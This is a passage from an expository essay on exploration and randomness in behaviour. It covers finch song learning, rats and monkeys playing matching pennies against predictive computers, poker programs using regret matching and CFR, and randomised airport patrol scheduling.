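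Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, tested the second possibility in adult Bengalese finches. A computer measured the pitch as each bird sang and played a loud burst of noise after certain variants. The birds' songs gradually shifted away from the pitches that set off the noise, and the shift lasted. So even the small variations in a practised song are enough for a bird to learn from. This does not prove that the brain produces the variations for that purpose, since a bird might also learn from accidental ones.

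LMAN's role makes it less likely that the variation in the song is just an accident. Dhawale and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Andalman and Fee found that LMAN both makes the song vary and sends the signal that pushes the pitch away from the noise. Over time, the motor pathway takes over this correction. In terms of the learning rule, LMAN at first supplies both the random variation and the learned change, which then becomes part of the usual song.

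In 2012, Charlesworth and others used a drug to reduce the variability that LMAN adds while leaving the rest of its loop working. They argued that the loop can learn from variation that arises elsewhere in the song system, as well as from LMAN's own. To do so, it would have to receive information about that variation.

### How much of the variation is exploration

Zai, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating the motor exploration in reinforcement learning* that, contrary to the simplest models of reinforcement learning, not all the variation in a bird's pitch is exploration. They reanalysed recordings of 18 adult zebra finches that heard a noise burst whenever they sang a chosen syllable on the wrong side of a pitch threshold. The experimenters reset the threshold every night according to the previous day's singing.

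All 18 birds moved away from the penalised pitches over a period of days, yet nine of them set off the noise more often in the evening than in the morning. This happened because the birds kept a daily rhythm from before training, in which their pitch, on average, fell during the day and jumped back overnight. If low notes triggered the noise, the daily fall carried a bird back towards the penalised pitches. A learner that adjusted all of its behaviour to reduce the penalty would not do this. The overnight jumps were no larger in the useful direction than before training, so the birds weren't catching up on their learning overnight.

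Zai and colleagues propose that the learning rule applies to only one part of the behaviour. In their model, the pitch of each rendition is the sum of three things:

pitch = exploration + learned shift + everything else

"Everything else" contains the bird's stable target pitch, the daily rhythm, a slow drift, and the effect of how much he has just sung. Only the exploration and the reward that follows it change the learned shift, apart from a slight shrinkage after every rendition that pulls the bird back towards his original song. The model counts a noise burst as −1 and its absence as 0, and does not subtract an average. The learning rate fitted to the birds averaged 0.003, about a thirtieth of the rate in the example above, so a bird would need hundreds of renditions to move his pitch by a few hertz.

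The researchers separated exploration from other sources of variation by assuming that it follows a bell curve and that each variation is independent of the one before. Defined this way, exploration made up 61% of the variance in pitch on average, and between 41% and 91% in individual birds. The slow drift, the daily rhythm and recent singing accounted for the rest in roughly equal parts. An observer who ignored the time of day would mistake the daily rhythm for randomness. Mitchell and colleagues raised this problem about leftover variation in animal behaviour.

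The new model also reproduced the birds' learning better than the classical model did. On a scale where 0 is the first day's threshold and 1 is the last day's, the birds ended at an average pitch of 0.89. Simulations of the new model reached 0.86, and those of the classical model reached 0.63. The researchers set most of the new model's extra parameters using songs from before the training and then kept them fixed, which limits the advantage a model usually gets from having more parameters to adjust.

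In a stronger test, the team surgically damaged LMAN to varying degrees in 20 birds. The extent of the damage explained 64% of the differences in how much the birds' estimated exploration fell, but only 30% of the differences in how much their total variance fell. The remaining variation did not fall. This supports the idea that the model's estimate of exploration roughly matches what LMAN contributes.

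The 61% figure still depends on how exploration is defined. Random muscle twitches may also be independent from one rendition to the next, and the model would then count them as exploration. Zai and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that such noise is small in a practised skill, but if it isn't, the true share is lower.

The model also conflicts with the conclusion of Charlesworth and others, because its learner has no information about variation from elsewhere. Zai and colleagues tried a version whose learner has this information. The typical gap between simulated and observed pitch was 6.3 hertz for that version and 5.8 for the basic model, a difference too small to settle the question.

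The birds did not explore more when the noise began, contrary to the third expectation about exploration. People did explore more in a similar task, in which 14 volunteers repeated "da" and heard noise when their pitch was on the wrong side of a threshold. Some volunteers also made sudden jumps in pitch, which the finches never did. Half of the 103 jumps came soon after a noise burst, compared with only a fifth of all utterances.

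### Do more variable learners learn faster?

According to the learning rule, a bird that explores more should learn faster, and Zai and colleagues found some evidence of this. Birds estimated to explore more improved more each day, with a correlation of 0.50, compared with only 0.06 for the other kinds of variation.

Age differences also suggest that variable song helps birds learn. In *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics across age and error size*, Kelly and Sober (2014) fitted Bengalese finches with tiny headphones that made their own song sound a semitone too high or too low. Finches about 106 days old, whose songs still varied more, corrected 52% of the error, and older birds corrected 40%. The young birds also adjusted over three times faster. When the error was three semitones, the young birds corrected about a third of it and the older birds almost none.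 But young birds differ from older ones in more than variability. Kelly and Sober also offer another explanation, which is that a bird responds most to errors that resemble sounds it has heard itself make, and a variable singer has heard a wider range.

The evidence in people is disputed. In a 2014 experiment by Wu and others, which Dhawale and colleagues review, volunteers reached from one point to another and received a score after each movement based on how closely their path matched a curve they couldn't see. People whose early movements varied more in the direction of the hidden curve learned it faster, and curves that matched people's natural variation were easier to learn. Wu and others found a similar pattern when volunteers learned to reach while a device pushed their hand off course.

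He, Liang and colleagues (2016), in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*, doubted that this holds in general. They ran four experiments with 20 people each. Each person did a task under two conditions, one of which made their movements more variable. The experimenters occasionally gave false feedback about where the hand had landed or how hard a finger had pressed, then measured how much of the false error people corrected on the next attempt. Learning was slower in the more variable condition in one experiment, faster in another, and not clearly different in the other two. The researchers also combined five earlier studies with 132 participants and found effectively no correlation (−0.06) between variability and learning speed.

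They explain the mixed results with a model of an ideal learner that corrects its errors. If its senses are imprecise, its movements vary more, and it should trust each error less and learn more slowly. If its body or surroundings keep changing, its movements also vary more, but it should learn faster to keep up. Variability can therefore go with either fast or slow learning, depending on its source.

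Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky, two of whom had worked on the 2014 study, suggest another reason for the disagreement. They distinguish planning noise, which arises in the brain, from execution noise, which arises in the muscles and the nerves that drive them. The brain can probably repeat a successful movement more easily when the success came from planning noise. In the study by He and colleagues, people could see their errors and correct for drifting plans while their variability was measured, so the measure may have captured mainly execution noise. Wu and colleagues measured variability without showing people their errors. Dhawale and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a rigorous test.

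In the experiments by He and colleagues and in the five earlier studies, people could see or feel the size and direction of their errors, so they didn't need to explore. A finch that hears a burst of noise, or a person who receives only a score, learns only whether the last attempt was good or bad. The results of He and colleagues therefore count against a general law that variability speeds learning, but they provide little evidence about learning from reward alone.

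The positive results also have a weakness, because people who vary more at first may also perform worse and so have more room to improve, as Friedman, Amiaz and Korman (2022) point out in *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training*. Adding variability from outside may not settle this. Zai and colleagues cite experiments in which artificial noise did not help people succeed, but that would be expected if a learner can use only the variation that its own brain registers.

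Newer results are still mixed. *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* (2026) measured how much people varied in their first five attempts after a change in visual feedback. In a curling task, people who varied more had higher learning rates, with a correlation of 0.81. In a reaching task, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Some of the early variability came from improvement, because a person who corrects an error quickly makes five rather different movements. Adjusting for this reduced the curling correlation to 0.64.

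A better test would measure exploration separately from noise. In *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, van Mastrigt, Smeets and van der Kooij (2020) asked people to shift their weight towards a target and sometimes rewarded them. To estimate exploration, the researchers measured how much the movement changed after an unrewarded attempt and subtracted how much it changed when people had no reason to explore, such as after a reward. Movements varied more after unrewarded attempts.

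Most models of this kind of learning, including Zai and colleagues' model of finches, treat each exploratory variation as an independent random draw. *The sign of exploration during reward-based motor learning is not independent from trial to trial* (2025) challenges that assumption for people. If the direction of one variation depends on the direction of the last, an observer who has seen a person's previous attempts can predict the next one better than chance.

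## Rats playing against a computer that predicts them

A songbird varies his song and learns from how each version turns out. An animal with an opponent has a harder problem, because whatever it learns can show up in its later choices as a pattern that the opponent can exploit. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, studied how rats deal with this. A rat started each trial at a port in the middle of a wall, then chose the left or right port. A computer searched the rat's earlier choices and rewards for patterns to predict its next choice. The rat could earn a reward only by choosing the other port.

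### Why an even split is the only safe policy

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. A player who always takes the same action has a pure strategy, and a player who chooses among actions with set probabilities has a mixed strategy. Suppose the rat goes left with probability p and the computer predicts left with probability q. The rat wins if it goes left when the computer predicts right, or right when the computer predicts left:

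chance of reward = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

A perfect pattern-finder would soon learn p, although it could not foresee any single choice. It would always predict the likelier side, so it would be wrong only when the rat took the less likely one:

chance of reward = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

A rat that goes left 70% of the time would earn a reward on 30% of trials, and one that goes left 60% of the time would earn it on 40%. The most it can earn is 50%, when p is one half. The first formula then gives one half for any q, so the rat earns 50% however the computer plays, and no other policy guarantees this.

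To play safely, the rat must also be equally likely to go left or right on every trial, whatever its earlier choices and rewards. A rat that strictly alternates goes left exactly half the time, but a computer that looks for patterns would predict every choice, and the rat would earn nothing.

Choosing left and right equally often at random earns a rat less than it could get against a weak opponent. If the computer predicts left on 60% of trials whatever the rat does, a rat that always goes right is rewarded on 60% of trials instead of 50%. But a computer that detected this habit could predict right every time and leave the rat with nothing. When both players choose evenly at random, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium probabilities are much harder to find in larger games such as poker, where programs compute them.

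### Monkeys that gave up only the patterns that cost them

*Mechanisms for Stochastic Decision Making in the Primate Frontal Cortex* (Lee and Wang, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which three monkeys played matching pennies against a computer by looking at one of two targets on a screen. A monkey won when it chose the same target as the computer. Swapping the labels of one player's targets turns this into the version where the animal wins by mismatching. At first, the computer chose at random. The three monkeys looked at the right-hand target on 70%, 90% and 33% of trials. These biases did not reduce their rewards, because every strategy wins half the time on average against a random opponent.

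The computer then began to look for patterns in the monkeys' choices. The three shares moved to between 49% and 51%, and the monkeys earned close to 50%. However, this program ignored which choices had won, and the monkeys still tended to repeat a choice that had just won and to switch after a loss. This habit became much weaker only when the next program looked for it too. The monkeys' choices were close to random for the first pattern-finding program but not for the second, which fits Eagle's point that randomness is relative to a predictor.

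An animal whose choices look nearly random may still be planning them, using a pattern too complicated for its opponent to find. In an experiment reported by the Yale Daily News, monkeys raised their earnings over time by countering the computer's strategy.

### Three opponents of rising strength

Tervo and colleagues built three computer opponents because they wanted one that rats could not outguess. The weakest resembled the most demanding program from the monkey experiments. It looked for a bias towards one port after each recent sequence of choices and rewards, up to three trials back, and acted only if the bias was large. The middle one acted on any bias. The strongest used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak clues into one strong prediction.

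In their first session against the weakest competitor, 12 rats earned rewards on an average of 41.6% of trials. They improved with practice, and some eventually earned rewards on up to 60%. Luck could not plausibly explain such scores, so these rats must have learned something about how the computer made its predictions and used it to outguess the computer.

The researchers checked that the other two competitors were stronger by replaying against them the choices rats had made against the weakest one. The same sequences would have earned 34.4% against the middle competitor and 30.6% against the strongest. Yet rats that actually played the stronger competitors earned about as much in their first session as rats that played the weakest. They did this by making their choices less patterned. The entropy of their sequences of four to six choices was higher against each stronger competitor.

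With practice, rats earned rewards on about 48% of trials against the strongest competitor, slightly but reliably below 50%. The computer therefore predicted about 52% of their choices. Tervo and colleagues could not tell whether the shortfall came from a small bias towards one port or from an imperfect source of randomness in the brain.

Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023), in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, reanalysed the sequences by estimating the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce each one. Rats settled on simple repeated patterns against the two weaker competitors, but their choices still looked random against the strongest. Zenil and colleagues suspect that the rats were imitating randomness by tracking their recent choices and avoiding long repeats. But avoiding repeats would make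 a rat easier to predict, because a right would become more likely than a left after several lefts. It would also require a memory of recent choices, whereas *ACC neural ensemble dynamics are structured by strategy prevalence*, a later paper from Tervo's group, describes the rats as making an independent choice on each trial. We can't determine which account is correct from any finite sequence of choices.

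### A hidden pattern that some rats never found

Rats facing the strongest competitor might have been outguessing it in a very complicated way, or they might have stopped using their experience altogether. To find out which, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without signaling the change to the rats. In the new game, the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. The middle competitor also kept running in the background, and rats that escaped its prediction earned a reward one time in ten.

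A rat that chooses at random completes left-left-right on one trial in eight. Counting the occasional extra rewards, it is rewarded on about 16% of trials, compared with 33% for a rat that repeats the pattern perfectly. So a rat that still noticed which choices were rewarded would have good reason to stop varying its behaviour.

The eight rats that had previously played the middle competitor reached 23.75% by the third session, about the same as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. The 16 rats that had previously played the strongest competitor reached only 14.5%, no better than random choice. Someone who tested both groups without knowing which competitor they had played before might have concluded that some of the rats could not learn the task.

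The second group had chances to learn the rewarded sequence. In the first session, these rats performed it by chance on 7.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the groups were small, so having fewer examples may still have slowed the second group's learning a little.

Another possibility is that the rats were still learning but were considering so many patterns that they had not yet reached the right one. The researchers tested this with simulated learners that kept a running estimate of how often each port gave a reward after each recent sequence of choices, up to six trials back. Every simulated learner that played as well as the rats against the strongest competitor was better than the rats at finding the hidden pattern. The simulations matched both the rats' good play and their poor learning only when the researchers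 withheld rewards from the learner in the new task. These results make the explanation unlikely, although the researchers tested only one family of learning rules.

### Switching the random mode on and off

The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, helps animals predict the results of their actions. Tervo and colleagues injected it with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Rats that had mastered the hidden pattern stopped producing it, and their reward rate fell from 25.1% to 16.7%. They could still move from the starting port to a reward port, so the drug had not simply disrupted their movements.

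Against the middle competitor, silencing the same region made the rats' choices more random and raised their reward rate from 44.5% to 47.6%. Their attempts to outguess this opponent had been reducing their rewards. Against the strongest competitor, silencing the region changed neither their reward rate nor the variability of their choices, as one would expect if they had already stopped relying on that region.

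The researchers then looked for what takes the region out of play. They suspected noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that a small cluster of brainstem neurons, the locus coeruleus, releases across much of the brain. They used engineered receptors, as Heston and colleagues did in finches, so that a drug injected into the anterior cingulate would either increase or suppress the release of noradrenaline there. Both treatments reversed the rats' usual behaviour in the hidden-pattern task:

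| Earlier opponent | Noradrenaline input | Reward in third session |
|---|---|---|
| Middle competitor | Unchanged | 23.75% |
| Middle competitor | Increased | 12.7% |
| Strongest competitor | Unchanged | 14.5% |
| Strongest competitor | Suppressed | 22.2% |

Only five rats received each treatment, but several checks support the result. When the rats in the second row later received an inactive injection and had to find a new pattern, they learned normally. Rats that had played against the strongest competitor did not recover their ability to learn after an inactive injection, or when the drug went outside the anterior cingulate. Suppressing the region's input of dopamine, another chemical messenger, did not restore learning either.

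Increasing the noradrenaline input also changed the behaviour of rats whose situation had stayed the same. In three rats that had mastered the hidden pattern, the researchers activated the noradrenaline fibres with light, and the reward rate fell from 25.3% to 18.9% because the rats were ignoring experience in a task that rewarded a pattern. In five rats playing the middle competitor, a drug that increased the input raised the reward rate from 41.4% to 48.3%, because ignoring experience helped against an opponent that punished patterns.

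Tervo and colleagues point out that fully random behaviour is normally a bad idea because it makes an animal insensitive to new information. They compare it to learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying after repeatedly finding that its actions make no difference.

In principle, a rat could choose at random and still keep track of which choices are rewarded. The simulated learners found the hidden pattern because they used every reward, and random play provides plenty of examples. The loss of learning may therefore come from the way the brain produces random choices rather than from randomness itself. *Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, by Aloor, Sit and colleagues, supports this idea. They recorded activity across the upper surface of the cortex while mice played a similar game. The cortex still responded strongly to each reward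 when the mice chose at random, but the strength of this response predicted their next choice only when they were following rewards. During random play, the mice apparently registered the reward without using it to choose.

These mice made biased, highly predictable choices at first and became unpredictable over weeks of play, according to *Understanding stochastic decision-making in competitive multi-agent environments*, a conference abstract by Aloor, Gauld and colleagues (2025).

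### Doubts about a single switch

Other experiments make it harder to treat noradrenaline as a simple switch between learning and randomness. In *Frontal noradrenergic and cholinergic transients exhibit distinct spatiotemporal dynamics during competitive decision-making*, Wang, Ortega and colleagues (2025) trained mice to lick a left or right spout in a game of matching pennies. The mice earned rewards on 46.2% of trials, and their sequences of three choices had an average entropy of about 2.9 bits out of a possible 3. In a further experiment, the team used light to activate noradrenaline fibres on one trial in ten. After a stimulated trial, the mice were more likely to switch sides.

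Activating these fibres with light made the mice switch more often, but did not detectably change their reward rate or their entropy over a session. More switching does not necessarily make an animal less predictable, since a mouse that switched every time would be perfectly predictable. The mice also had little room to improve, because their reward rate was already about 46%, whereas the rats that benefited from extra noradrenaline started at 41%. But the mice also switched more in a simple task where switching brought no advantage. Activating fibres in the visual cortex had the same effect as activating those in the frontal cortex, whereas Tervo and colleagues had found an effect only when the drug reached the anterior cingulate. Light in one region may have affected others because the fibres branch to supply several regions.

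In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) trained rats to find food in a maze and then moved the food. Rats with less noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate kept entering empty arms for longer, as if still relying on an outdated model of the maze. That fits the account by Tervo and colleagues. However, neither changing the noradrenaline input nor silencing the anterior cingulate affected how quickly the rats learned the new locations. The treatment may have reached too few neurons, or this kind of learning may depend less on the anterior cingulate than finding a hidden sequence does.

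The locus coeruleus also appears to take part in learning, so it probably does more than turn learning off. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* describes neurons there that became active when mice switched choices and when a reward was better or worse than expected, a signal that drives learning.

It is also unclear how much of an animal's learning depends on the anterior cingulate. In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, mice needed the region to update their strategies based on where each action would lead, but not to repeat actions that had been rewarded. If rats are similar, disabling the region would stop them from outguessing an opponent but could leave them in the habit of repeating choices that had won. The strongest competitor would have exploited that habit, so some other change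 in the brain may have suppressed it.

### People who turn random after a loss

People also switch between outguessing their opponent and choosing almost randomly, but they can do so from one trial to the next. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019), students played a version of matching pennies as a fox or a rabbit. On each trial, both players chose to "freeze" or "run". The fox won if the choices matched, and the rabbit won if they differed.

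In most of the experiments, the opponent was a computer that switched between the two options at a fixed rate, from 20% to 80% of trials depending on the opponent. Its choices were otherwise random and did not depend on what the student did. Suppose a fox faces a rabbit that switches on 80% of trials. After a win, both have just made the same choice and the rabbit will probably switch, so the fox should switch too. After a loss, the rabbit will probably switch to the fox's last choice, so the fox should stay. A fox that follows this rule wins 80% of the time, while one that flips a coin wins 50%.

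Students adjusted their choices to the opponent in roughly this way after wins, but after losses they switched about half the time, almost regardless of whom they were playing. Having one second instead of 0.3 seconds between trials made no difference, so a lack of time doesn't explain the switching. They also didn't consistently make more mistakes in carrying out their choices, as we would expect if they were generally confused.

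Recordings of electrical activity from 25 students' scalps suggest that the students knew about their opponent's habits but set that knowledge aside after a loss. After a win, the signal over the middle of the forehead and crown contained information about those habits. After a loss, this information appeared at first but had almost vanished about 400 milliseconds after the result.

Students whose choices became more random after losses won less often, even after the researchers accounted for how well each student generally adapted to the opponent and for habits such as repeating the last choice. A loss is weak evidence that a player has misread the opponent, since even the ideal fox in the example loses one trial in five.

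The computer opponents never tried to predict the students, so the students didn't need random choices to protect them. Kikumoto and Mayr therefore also had students play each other in pairs, where opponents could notice and exploit habits. The players again relied on what they knew of their opponent mainly after wins, and those who abandoned this knowledge more after losses again won less. This is a correlation, and some other difference between the players could explain it. Kikumoto and Mayr suggest that random choice may still be a safe default against a strong opponent. Students who had just met may not have been strong enough opponents for random choice to help, whereas Tervo and colleagues' rats faced a program that could find patterns two simpler programs had missed.

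## Poker programs and airport patrols that compute how random to be

The rats' safe policy against the computer was to choose each port half the time, because both ports gave the same reward. When the options are worth different amounts, the safest probabilities are usually uneven, and someone has to calculate them. Poker programs do this so that opponents can't work out what cards they hold. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used similar calculations to place checkpoints, so that an attacker who watches the airport can't tell which road will be unguarded.

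### A bet that gives away the hand

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe a player who, in a given situation, bets only with the best possible hand. Opponents who know this always fold to that bet, so the player's best hands win very little.

A small game shows how bluffing helps. Two players each put two chips in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to get a strong or a weak card, and the caller has a card that beats the weak one and loses to the strong one. The bettor can show the cards at once or bet two more chips. After a bet, the caller can fold and lose the pot, or match the two chips and see the cards. Betting with the strong card never wins less than showing it, so the bettor only has to decide how often to bluff by betting with the weak one.

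| Bettor's average winnings per hand | Caller always calls | Caller always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 1 | 0 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 0 | 2 |

A bettor who never bluffs wins four chips with the strong card if the caller calls, and loses two with the weak card, for an average gain of one chip. Once the caller learns to fold, the bettor wins two with the strong card and loses two with the weak one, for an average of zero. Bluffing every time also averages zero, because the caller can call every bet.

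If the bettor bluffs with probability b, the bettor's average winnings per hand are 1 − b chips against a caller who always calls and 2b against one who always folds. The two are equal when b is one third, and the bettor then averages two thirds of a chip per hand whatever the caller does. With this policy, three bets in four come from a strong card, so a call wins four chips a quarter of the time and loses four the rest of the time. That is an average loss of two chips, the same as folding, so knowing the bettor's probabilities doesn't help the caller. The caller's own safe policy is to call two bets in three, which limits the bettor to the same two thirds of a chip.

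### Finding the probabilities by regret matching

Algebra is enough for this game, but two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁴ possible positions in its tree of play. Programs for large games learn their probabilities by repeated play, often with a method called regret matching, which goes back to a paper that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000. An action's regret is a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action. The method repeats four steps:

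1. Play with the current probabilities, which are equal at the start.
2. Work out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current probabilities, and subtract what the player's own mix earned.
3. Add the result to that action's regret.
4. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its regret, ignoring actions whose regret is negative. If no action has a positive regret, make the probabilities equal again.

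In the first round of the small game, the bettor bluffs half the time and the caller calls half the time. The bettor earns 0.75, but would have earned 1 by always bluffing and 0.5 by never bluffing. Bluffing therefore has a regret of 0.25 and not bluffing has a regret of −0.25, so the bettor bluffs every time in round two. The caller would have lost less in round one by always calling, so the caller calls every time in round two. The bluffs now fail, and the bettor would have earned one chip more by never bluffing. The total regret for not bluffing rises to 0.75, while the total for bluffing stays at 0.25, so the bettor bluffs a quarter of the time in round three.

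| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Regret for not bluffing | Regret for bluffing | Regret for calling | Regret for folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | −1.50 | 0.25 | −1.00 |

(The regrets are the totals at the end of each round.)

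The probabilities keep swinging. By round eight the caller always folds, and in round ten the bettor starts bluffing again. Only each player's average over all the rounds approaches the safe policy. After four rounds, the bettor has bluffed 44% of the time on average and the caller has called 88% of the time. A bettor who keeps to 44% earns at least 0.56 chips per hand, and a caller who keeps to 88% loses at most 0.88. These two amounts differ by 0.31, the sum of the players' largest regrets (1.00 and 0.25) divided by the four rounds.

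The same relation holds in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. So if regret per round shrinks towards zero, the average policies must approach safe ones. Total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts the upper limit on the gap to a tenth.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, extends this idea to every decision in a long game. A common version simulates a hand, goes back over one player's decisions, and estimates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It can do this because it controls all the players and has access to their current probabilities. *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speedup from compiling the game to run on graphics processors.

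### Pluribus

Brown and Sandholm used a form of CFR to build Pluribus, which in 2019 became the first program to beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In this game, players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and bet in four rounds. Pluribus learned a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself for eight days on one 64-core server, without data from human games. The computing power would have cost about $144 to rent. To make the game manageable, the program treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time.

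Pluribus used this stored strategy mainly in the first round of betting. After that, it searched for a better one as it played. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why searching the way a chess program does would have failed. Against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time, always playing rock earns as much as any other strategy. A program that only compares the values of its moves could settle on rock, and then lose every game to an opponent who switches to paper. To avoid this, Pluribus's search allowed each player four ways to continue: the stored strategy, or a version of it that folded more, called more or raised more. To keep its bluffs in proportion to its strong bets, Pluribus also computed what it would do with every hand it might be holding before acting on its real cards.

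Thirteen professionals, each with over $1 million in career winnings, took turns playing in groups of five against one copy of Pluribus. Over 10,000 hands, the program won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands after a correction for luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the true margin could be from about zero to about 10 big blinds per 100 hands. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies, and Pluribus won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Pluribus never adapted to its opponents, but the professionals in the first experiment could study its habits over 12 days because every player kept the same alias.

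### Game-playing programs since then

Newer programs play games with far more hidden information. In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, which can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues chose a long series partly because strong Stratego play involves so much randomness that good players sometimes beat better ones.

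A program for the online strategy game Generals.io beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18, as Straka, Lisý and Schmid report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

General-purpose language models played poker much worse in tests from the first half of 2026. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player hold'em against a program that plays close to an equilibrium. The program belongs to their employer, a company that sells poker training. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. When its opponent opened with a raise, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could have inferred its cards from its bets. The models also mixed their actions much less than the company's program did.

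Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave a newer model, GPT-5.5, rules written by expert players, including tables of how often to take each action with each opening hand. With these rules, its losses against the same program fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The rules covered much more than randomisation, so the improvement can't be credited to that alone.

### What a guarantee covers

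In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses equilibrium probabilities will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium, so researchers measure their exploitability, the average amount an ideal opponent could win from them, which is zero at an equilibrium. Randomness protects a player only if the probabilities are right. According to *BluffJAX* (2026), a player who chooses uniformly at random in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, has an exploitability of 0.46 chips per hand. In the tests by Provost and colleagues, a uniformly random player lost 285 big blinds per 100 hands, over four times as much as one that always folded.

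The guarantee limits only the average loss, not the loss on any single hand. In the small game, a bettor with the safe policy still loses four chips whenever the caller calls a bluff. Someone who knows the bettor's probabilities can't predict whether the bettor will bluff on the next weak card, but can calculate the worst average result any caller could cause.

Playing matches against the bettor may not reveal that worst case. Suppose a tester uses a caller with the safe policy of calling two bets in three. Against this caller, a bettor who never bluffs earns two thirds of a chip per hand, the same as a bettor with the ideal policy, so the test would show no weakness. Yet a caller who always folds would reduce the never-bluffing bettor's winnings to zero. Provost and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has this limit. Their program doesn't adapt, so it penalises actions that are bad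 against perfect play, but not good actions taken too often or too rarely.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) found a hidden weakness in a program for Pokémon battles. The program broke even against fixed opponents but lost to one that calculated good replies to its strategy. The program did worst when it chose moves at random according to its own probabilities, because these gave too much weight to moves a well-informed opponent could punish.

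With three or more players, even a perfectly calculated equilibrium may not protect the player who uses it. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each calculate a different one and take their place in it, two of them may end up side by side. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because a strategy from one equilibrium is as safe against a strategy from another.

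The learning methods also lose part of their guarantee in games with more players, where CFR still drives regret per round towards zero but the average strategies need not approach an equilibrium. Exact methods struggle even with very small games. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that a recent exact method could not solve the full version of three-player Kuhn poker within 24 hours. The evidence for Pluribus's strength in six-player poker is therefore its match results against those professionals, which can't rule out that another strategy would do better against it. Brown and Sandholm mention that people learned to beat programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 after gaining experience against them, possibly because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium.

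### One guard and two terminals

A patrol faces much the same problem as the bettor. Suppose an airport has one guard and two terminals, worth 5 and 1 to an attacker. An attacker gains the full value of an unguarded terminal and nothing from a guarded one. If the guard is at the first terminal with probability p and otherwise at the second, the attacker's expected gain is 5(1 − p) at the first and p at the second. The two gains are equal when p is 5/6.

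| Guard's schedule | Expected gain at first terminal | Expected gain at second terminal | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first terminal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair coin flip each day | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First terminal with probability 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The best schedule leaves the more valuable terminal unguarded one day in six and limits the attacker's average gain to 5/6, compared with 1 if that terminal is always guarded. The coin flip is the worst of the three because it guards the terminals with the wrong probabilities.

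These figures also depend on what the terminals are worth. If the second one were really worth 3, the schedule in the last row would leave the attacker an expected gain of 2.5 there. The right probability would then be 5/8, which would limit the gain to about 1.9.

### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, the airport's police began using a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November they began using it for dog patrols too. They had too few officers to cover every road and terminal. They had previously used a fixed sequence of checkpoints, which an attacker could have learned.

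Pita, Jain and colleagues (2008), in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before choosing. They assume that attackers may know the exact probabilities, though not the day's draw. One of their examples shows that a leader can benefit from committing openly. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

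| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader picks B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

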